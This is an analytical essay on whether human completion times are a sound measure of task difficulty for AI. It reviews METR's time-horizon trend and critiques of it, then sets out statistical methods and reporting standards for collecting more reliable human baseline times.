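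METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating how hard each task was for AI, instead of reading its difficulty straight off the human time. They used item response theory, which in its simplest form is one equation:

log odds of success = ability of the AI − difficulty of the task

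Nobody observes either quantity on the right. But a task that only the strongest systems pass must be difficult, and a system that passes difficult tasks must be able, so a computer can search for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits all the passes and fails together. Nguyen and Fithian then related difficulty to human time:

difficulty = f(log human time) + effect of the task's family + the task's own deviation

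METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that could bend to fit the data but never fall. All 26 systems shared the same spline. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each system and found no improvement, probably because a single system has too few results to show the curve's shape.

The fitted curve is nearly straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is so flat that a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one.

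A tenfold longer horizon can therefore mean very different things. The table gives illustrative success rates for two models, using METR's typical slope and, in the last row, an extreme case where difficulty doesn't rise between 3 and 30 minutes.

| | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, model with a 3-minute horizon | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Straight line, model with a 30-minute horizon | 88% | 50% | 12% |
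| Flat from 3 to 30 minutes, either model | 50% | 50% | 12% |

Suppose one model has a 3-minute time horizon and another has a 30-minute one. If difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with human time, the second model is much better than the first at everything. If difficulty is flat over that range, a very small improvement takes a model from the 3-minute horizon to the 30-minute one.

Allowing for the bend also improved predictions for new task families. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted better than the best straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Much of the gain came from six mostly GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's original confidence interval.

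Nguyen and Fithian assume the human times are accurate, so errors in those times could have caused some of the flatness. On short tasks, reading instructions and submitting answers take up a large and variable share of the time, so a task recorded as 6 minutes could easily involve more real work than one recorded as 12.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their statistical model doesn't use release dates, so the growth that appears when its estimates are plotted against time can't come from a trend built into the model. They also plotted the AI systems' abilities instead of their horizons. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² of 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how able AI systems are at its tasks than of how long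 those tasks take people.

### Outside METR's suite

In its 2025 follow-up, METR estimated horizons on other existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer's graphical interface. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of these benchmarks, had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A person can click a button in a second, so human time barely reflects the skill that these models lacked.

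The gap can be just as large in physical work. In METR's January note, Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of only about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. An "hour of human work" therefore differs in difficulty for AI from one domain to another, and a horizon means little unless the domain is named. The pace of progress varied less. Computer-use horizons started much lower but were doubling about as fast as the others, although Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months per doubling.

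In a newer benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), computer tasks that take people longer are more often hard for AI agents, but the link is loose. Two annotators timed each task. Of the tasks that take a skilled user less than 30 minutes, 44% were hard for agents, compared with 57% of those between 30 minutes and 2 hours and 76% of longer ones. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that this departs from METR's pattern, because seeing the screen and interacting with it make many quick tasks hard.

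Human time can also make AI look too weak. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI work on over 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people around an hour and a half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that quarter, had a horizon of 18 minutes on METR's tasks, so METR's typical slope would predict about 20% success on tasks that take an hour and a half. The two projects judged success differently, which may account for part of the gap. Nguyen and Fithian cite the same research as evidence that human time predicts AI success only weakly across such varied work.

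Substitutes for human time were even worse measures of difficulty for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 freelance programming jobs with the prices clients paid, o1's success had no significant correlation with price. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as HCAST, and Kwa wrote in January that he still didn't know the reason. More expensive jobs should generally take longer, but price also reflects how urgent the job is and how well the client bargains, so it may be a poor measure of hours. Checking this would require timing people on a sample of the jobs.

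The length of a video is also a bad predictor of how hard questions about it are. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under 2 minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps to answering a question about it. This result fits the idea that long tasks are hard for AI when they take longer because they have more steps that can go wrong. A video's length isn't a good estimate of human time either, because a person can skip through it.

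### Whether difficulty tiers predict AI success

SWE-bench Verified's time bands seem to rank bugs roughly by how hard they are for AI. When Kwa and colleagues fitted their curve to results on the benchmark, o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes. The curve therefore predicts that o1 fixes more than half of the bugs in the 15-minute to 1-hour band and fewer than half in the 1-to-4-hour band. Claude 3 Opus, a weaker model, had a horizon of 50 seconds, so it would fail most bugs even in the lowest band.

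Users can rely on the bands to some extent to tell which bugs are harder, but the bands are much less reliable for measuring how much harder they are. Claude 3 Opus had a time horizon nearly eight times as long on METR's own tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's was slightly shorter on METR's tasks. Users therefore can't rely on the bands to tell how much better o1 is than Claude 3 Opus.

The results on FrontierMath are less clear. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% of those in Tier 4. The model did worse on the harder tier, as expected, but Tier 4 had only 48 problems, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had also seen many of the solutions. On the problems whose solutions Epoch AI had held back, the model did better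 on Tier 4, solving 55% compared with 42% in the lower tiers. This shows that the tiers did little to predict which problems the model would solve, but with only 20 Tier 4 problems in the comparison, it doesn't show that Tier 4 was easier.

Mistakes in the problems may have blurred the difference. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly is still marked wrong, so the problem looks extremely hard whatever its tier.

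Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of the problems and most leading models solved none. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The corrections made the later test fairer, but they can explain only a small part of the rise.

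The label "research-level" was thus a good predictor of AI failure in the summer of 2025, but it was useless 14 months later. The scores alone don't show how much the models improved. They may have become vastly better at mathematics, or the Tier 4 problems may be so similar in difficulty for AI that a moderate improvement was enough to solve nearly all of them.

### Whether any measure is a scale of capability

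Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the same ambiguity affects every measure of AI capability. Claims that progress is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger advance than another, require an interval scale, on which equal steps always represent equal differences. Celsius is an interval scale because the increase from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that nobody has such a scale for AI.

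The argument is that a test score doesn't exactly match the trait the test measures, and that trait doesn't exactly match what people care about. People usually still rank in the same order on all three. Someone who answers 6 out of 10 questions correctly on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who answers 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Score differences would show how much better one person is only if both relationships were almost as exact as physical laws.

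Time horizons look more promising than test scores, because hours have a true zero, so 4 hours is twice as long as 2. Lewis objects that human time may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. Psychologists often model completion times this way, with each equal step in difficulty multiplying the time a person needs by the same factor. An AI model that improved by equal steps would then have an exponentially growing horizon because of how people work rather than how AI improves. Nguyen and Fithian's results are compatible with this, since their ability scores rise in step with the logarithm of METR's horizons.

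Treating hours as units of capability also has odd consequences. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, so measured in hours, AI improved more between these two versions than in its entire history up to Opus 4.5. This happens with any exponential trend, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use human times, but Lewis thinks its intervals are no more real. They depend on the shape of the curve that Epoch AI assumes relates a model's ability to its score. Lewis points out that a nearly straight line fits the benchmark data about as well as the S-shaped curve Epoch AI chose.

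Lewis also doubts that the index independently confirms the acceleration METR found in 2024. Around that time, AI companies introduced reasoning models and benchmark designers released many tests of reasoning, and this overlap could have made the new models' gains look larger. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

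Lewis suggests that the acceleration in METR's chart has a similar cause in the change from the very short SWAA tasks to HCAST, which may separate models more sharply. But the timing fits badly, because models could already do almost all the short tasks about a year before the acceleration. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 passed 95% of SWAA and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 98%.

Several researchers defend measuring AI capability in human-based units, but don't claim that each unit is an equal step in capability. Kwa describes the time horizon as an intuitive way to compare AI with people, and considers the long-run trend more important than any single model's figure. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) says that hours allow more meaningful comparisons with people than raw benchmark scores do, but that they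 don't measure different mental abilities on a single scale. It proposes separate scales for reasoning, knowledge and other abilities, with levels set by the share of the world's population that would succeed.

Lewis accepts that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. But usefulness hasn't followed horizons closely so far. As horizons grew from about 1 hour to 5, the results of METR's developer trials moved only from a slowdown to a modest, uncertain speed-up. Lewis therefore considers economic data the least bad summary of progress. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a forum post, also recommends tracking specific milestones and how much people use AI.

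Lewis's objection is strong against statements such as "AI became twice as capable this year", but much weaker against the statement that a model completes half of the 12-hour software tasks in a particular suite. Anyone can check the second statement by timing people and running the model. An employer can also compare 12 hours with the length of its own projects, but can't do the same with an index score of 150.

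Forecasts of when AI will do a month of work need the relationship between human time and AI difficulty to continue beyond 30 hours, though they don't need an interval scale of capability. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will continue. If difficulty were flat between 40 and 160 hours, horizons could jump from a week of work to a month with hardly any improvement in the models. If it rose more steeply there, horizons would seem to stall even while the models kept improving at the same rate.

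## How to obtain more reliable ratings

More reliable human completion times would remove one source of doubt, though human time would still be an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Most of the faults in existing times have a known remedy. Some remedies take almost no extra work, because benchmark designers only need to keep data they already collect. Others take hundreds of hours of expert work, so it matters how those hours are used.

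### Training raters and checking their estimates

The easiest way to improve expert estimates is to train raters on anchor tasks, which are tasks that several people have already been timed completing. Raters estimate how long each anchor took and see the measured time before moving on to the next. Estimating a set of anchors that took between 5 minutes and 8 hours to complete would take an afternoon. The training should mainly reduce differences in raters' standards, such as when one pictures a maintainer doing the task and another pictures a newcomer.

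Nobody seems to have tested whether training raters on labeled examples improves their time estimates. OpenAI trained its SWE-bench developers on labels from its own engineers, who hadn't timed the work either. The results for job ratings are discouraging, since training made no significant difference among students and ordinary staff. Raters also pick up any errors in the examples they learn from. METR's task lengths, for instance, leave out the people who failed, so raters who learn from them will learn to leave those people out too.

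A calibration subset is better supported. An expert estimates every task before anyone attempts it, and the designer then picks some of the tasks at random and has people do them. Comparing the two sets of numbers gives a correction for the tasks nobody timed:

log(timed length) = a + b × log(estimate)

The intercept a captures an error that is the same for all tasks, and the slope b captures an error that grows with task length. If a is 0 and b is 0.7, with lengths in hours, a 1-hour estimate stays at 1 hour and a 16-hour estimate becomes 7 hours.

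Estimates need to come before the baselines, because someone who has seen a measured time can't give an independent estimate. METR already has estimates made in this order, but only for tasks that somebody later completed, and those tasks are probably easier than they looked. Choosing at random which tasks to baseline avoids that problem, provided the designer also counts failed attempts.

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a small check of this kind in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*. They built HST-Bench, a set of 753 search and coding tasks with human completion times, and saved money by using published time ranges for the 79 hardest coding problems. They then timed people on eight of those problems, chosen at random, and all eight times fell within the published ranges. This is some reassurance, but if three in ten of the ranges were wrong, a random sample of eight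 would still include none of the wrong ones about one time in seventeen.

METR could time people on ten of the 26 tasks of 8 hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 that have only estimates. Timing each of the ten once would take perhaps 160 hours. Given the scatter METR has found, this would show the estimates' average bias to within a factor of about 2.2. That could rule out the almost ninefold overstatement that would make a 7-month doubling time look like 4 months, but it couldn't detect an overstatement of 50%.

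### Separating slow people from long tasks

When each task has one baseliner, a long recorded time could mean a long task or a slow person. A crossed design separates the two by having several people do the same tasks. Full crossing, in which everyone does every task, is expensive, but partial overlap is enough.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor A | 30 min | 60 min | |
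| Contractor B | | 120 min | 240 min |

From the raw times, task 3 looks eight times as long as task 1. But B took twice as long as A on the task they shared. If B is always half as fast, task 3 is only four times as long as task 1. The general model is

log(time) = length of the task + slowness of the person + error

where the first two terms are also on the logarithmic scale. One shared task is far too few in practice, because a contractor might have had a bad day, but the same calculation works with dozens of people and tasks as long as the overlaps connect them all. The model assumes that a slow person is slow at everything by the same factor. Specialists break that assumption, so designers should cross people within a field and not ask a security expert to train a neural network.

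METR could carry out part of this remedy at no extra cost by publishing an anonymous ID for the contractor with each recorded time. Its contractors already do many tasks each, so anyone could then fit the model. The remedy also requires assigning contractors tasks they wouldn't have chosen, which is expensive.

### Using failed attempts

Survival analysis can use the failed attempts that METR discards. It treats a failed 6-hour attempt as evidence that the person needed more than 6 hours, which statisticians call a right-censored time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, treating any agent that hasn't ended its episode by step 20 as censored at that step.

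Suppose six people attempt a task with a 6-hour limit. Three finish, after 2, 3 and 5 hours. One gives up after 4 hours, and two are still working when the time runs out. METR's method would take the geometric mean of the three successful times, which is 3.1 hours.

The Kaplan-Meier method instead estimates what share of people would not yet have finished at each point in time. Whenever someone finishes, it multiplies the previous share by the fraction of those still working who did not finish at that time.

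| Hours | Working just before | Finish | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |

The person who gave up after 4 hours counts as still working at 2 and 3 hours, but not at 5. The share of people who have not finished first drops below half at 5 hours, so the estimated median is 5 hours.

Kaplan-Meier makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it can't give a median if more than half of the people are still unfinished at the end. A log-normal curve can still give one in that case, and with the scatter METR found among its baseliners, it puts the median in this example at 5.6 hours. A curve that assumes a constant chance of finishing in each hour gives 6.0 hours. The choice of curve affects the estimate much less here than whether the failures are counted.

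Failed attempts can help check a time estimate. Suppose a researcher estimates that a task takes 4 hours, and three contractors each work on it for 8 hours without finishing. If the estimate were right and the contractors failed only because they ran out of time, this would happen less than 1% of the time. METR may have many failed attempts at tasks that now have only estimates.

The weak point is the assumption that people who stop would otherwise have gone on like everyone else, which isn't true of contractors who chose a task outside their field. Designers should therefore record why each person stopped and leave out those who lacked the required expertise. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in AI research, reduces the problem by paying each expert to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before the task begins. This preparation is expensive, and it changes what is timed, because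 the recorded time excludes those hours.

The analysis also needs to give each task its own length, instead of using one curve for all tasks, because *Within-task hazards of AI agents* raises a problem with mixing easy and hard tasks.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis has shown that using failed attempts is feasible. METR's March note lists the failures among the improvements it could not yet make.

### Many tasks or many baselines

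Suppose a designer has 480 hours of expert time and wants to measure a model with a horizon of about 8 hours. If an attempt at a task of that length takes 8 hours on average, there is enough time for 60 attempts. The table shows how precisely three designs would measure the horizon. We assume that the slope is typical of METR's, that every expert attempt succeeds, and that the model either always passes or always fails a given task.

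| Design | 95% range for the model's horizon |
|---|---|
| 60 tasks, 1 baseline each | Within a factor of 1.9 |
| 20 tasks, 3 baselines each | Within a factor of 2.9 |
| 10 tasks, 6 baselines each | Within a factor of 4.4 |

Collecting one baseline on each of many tasks is much better than collecting several on each of fewer tasks. Tasks of the same length differ so much in how hard they are for AI that the error in a single baseline adds only about 15% to the variance each task contributes. Adding tasks reduces the error from both sources, while adding baselines per task reduces only the baseline error, which is the smaller of the two.

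New tasks aren't free, however. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, report that each task in KNOWS, their benchmark of office work on the web, took 9 to 18 hours of expert work to build. Allowing for this, the best number of baselines per task is roughly

√(0.15 × hours to build a task ÷ hours per attempt)

With 13.5 hours of building, this gives 2 baselines for a half-hour task and 0.5, in practice one, for an 8-hour task. Designers should repeat baselines on short tasks, where they take little time, and add more long tasks instead of repeating baselines on the ones they have.

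This design measures the model's level by how long the long tasks took the people who did them. It can't give a trend, because a trend compares that model with older ones whose horizons lie among short tasks, and different people may have done those. If the people who did the long tasks are twice as fast as those who did the short ones, no number of single baselines will reveal the difference, since no task has a time from both groups.

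A designer who wants to measure the trend should therefore set aside part of the budget for shared tasks. One person from each group could do each of 40 one-hour tasks, which would take 80 hours in total. That would measure the difference in speed between the groups to within a factor of about 1.4, enough to detect a twofold gap. The remaining 400 hours would cover 50 long tasks instead of 60, which widens the range for the horizon from a factor of 1.9 to 2.0. This small loss of precision is worth accepting because the shared tasks would show whether an hour means the same thing at both ends of the chart.

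The shared tasks also show how much baseliners scatter, which a suite of single baselines can't. SIMEX and other noise corrections need that figure.

If baseline times vary as much as METR's did, estimating a single task's length to within a factor of 2 takes 5 successful baselines, and estimating it to within a factor of 1.5 takes 15. Only anchor tasks are likely to be worth that effort.

### Predicting human time from AI results

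*BRIDGE* (February 2026) offers a way to avoid most of this expense by using AI models' passes and fails to predict how long tasks take humans. It combines results on METR's 170 original tasks with results on SWE-bench Verified, GDPval, Cybench and MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. About half of the possible model-task pairs have a result.

The first step is an item response model with one more parameter than the simplest version:

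log odds of success = discrimination × (ability of the AI − difficulty of the task)

Discrimination is how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. The second step is to fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line accounts for 81% of the variance. The third step is to apply the line to tasks without human times.

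On Cybench, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the first-solve time, but they accounted for only 45% of the variance, so part of the apparent accuracy may come from the tasks having similar times. *BRIDGE* also left out every challenge that no model solved, which probably removed many of the longest. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions rose from one time band to the next and matched the bands better than estimates from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. But the bands are annotators' guesses, and the few bugs METR timed suggest that the guesses for the lowest band are much too short.

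The result is worse on GDPval, where the predicted times are most often around 4 to 15 minutes but the people who wrote the tasks reported a median of 4 hours. The scoring may be partly responsible, because an AI judge marked the work without seeing an expert's answer. But the method would still give short times for any work that is easy for AI.

Using the predicted times to measure AI is therefore circular. If models fail a task because they can't click a small button, *BRIDGE* will predict that the task takes a person hours. A horizon measured in those hours is only the model's ability score in different units, so it can't show whether tasks that are hard for AI also take people a long time. The justification for the straight line is also circular, because it starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. *BRIDGE* presents its doubling time of about 6 months as independent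 support for METR's trend, but it uses METR's human times to set its scale.

Nguyen and Fithian call the general approach behind such methods "capability anchoring", and they say users should ask, among other things, whether the human annotation is measured well. Predictions from AI results can't show whether it is. Their own finding also limits how accurate the predictions can be. If 3-minute and 25-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, nobody can use AI results to tell them apart.

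The method could still help designers decide which tasks to time again. If a task is recorded as taking 8 hours but models succeed on it about as often as on 20-minute tasks, it is worth timing again. Designers would also have to re-time some randomly chosen tasks, because correcting only the times that disagree with AI results would make human time look like a better predictor of AI success than it is.

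### How recent benchmarks collect times

For most of HST-Bench, Alazraki and colleagues collected times for each task from at least three people who answered correctly. The annotators were paid graduates in computer science or related fields. They read the task, started a stopwatch, and stopped it when they had the answer. Agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86), though high agreement is easier to reach when tasks range from a few seconds to an hour.

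Three completion times per task is more than most benchmarks have, but two details limit what they can correct. Alazraki and colleagues discard wrong answers, as METR does. They also discard times more than two standard deviations from the task's average, but this rule can't remove anything from a set of three, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. A set needs at least six values before one can lie that far out. HST-Bench also excludes reading time, while HCAST includes it, so a "5-minute task" in HST-Bench takes longer overall than one in HCAST.

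Gill and colleagues reconstructed working times from Google Drive's record of when people edited a document, which logs activity about every three minutes. They treated a gap of more than an hour as the end of a session, then added up the session lengths to get the task's time. The times for 22 tasks ranged from 24 minutes to 18.8 hours, with a median of 2.3 hours.

Edit logs cost little to collect and suit work that people spread over several days, which is hard to time otherwise. But the recorded time would include a 55-minute lunch break and miss an hour of reading before the first edit. The team also used the documents to debug its scoring programs, so some of the recorded time may be debugging. Each task also had only one person's time. Gill and colleagues estimate that timing one independent person on each of their 110 tasks would have cost about $5,000 at $15 an hour, and they decided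 against it. At METR's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, it would have cost $16,500 to $33,000.

### What a benchmark should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), which covers tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, has the most detailed reporting standard for human baselines. At a minimum, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they scored. For full credit, they must also explain how they recruited people, give the uncertainty in the scores, and disclose any important difference between the human and AI tests.

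McCaslin and colleagues draw on recommendations by Wei and colleagues (2025), who found that human baselines in machine learning often have too few participants. Wei and colleagues recommend using a power calculation to work out in advance how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. They also warn that designers often shorten or change the test that people take to save money, which makes the comparison with AI less fair.

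*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise recommends giving people and AI the same instructions and tools, and it proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would suit a test of general reasoning, but most such adults couldn't finish an HCAST task, so their times would be nearly useless for METR. Designers have to decide what kind of people to time before they decide how many to recruit.

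Current practice falls well short of these standards. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found that 15% of language research papers reporting human evaluations of long texts omitted the sample size, 23% omitted the number of annotators, and none used a power calculation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with McCaslin and colleagues' standard and found that many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

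These standards mostly concern how well people score, and a difficulty rating needs some further details. A benchmark that states human times should report at least the following:

1. Whether each task's length is measured, estimated or fixed in advance.
2. Who supplied it, including how many different people, how the designers recruited and paid them, and how well they knew the project.
3. When the clock started and stopped, the time limit, and which tools people could use.
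4. Every attempt, including failures, with the time spent and the reason for stopping.
5. An anonymous code for the person behind each time or estimate.
6. Each rater's original answer, and whether the rater had seen the solution, a measured time or someone else's rating.
7. How the designers combined the answers, and how far they scattered, with separate figures for the longest tasks.

The fourth and fifth items matter most, because without them outsiders can't do a survival analysis or separate slow people from long tasks. Designers who keep their tasks secret so that AI companies can't train on them could still publish all seven items, since none requires revealing a task's text.
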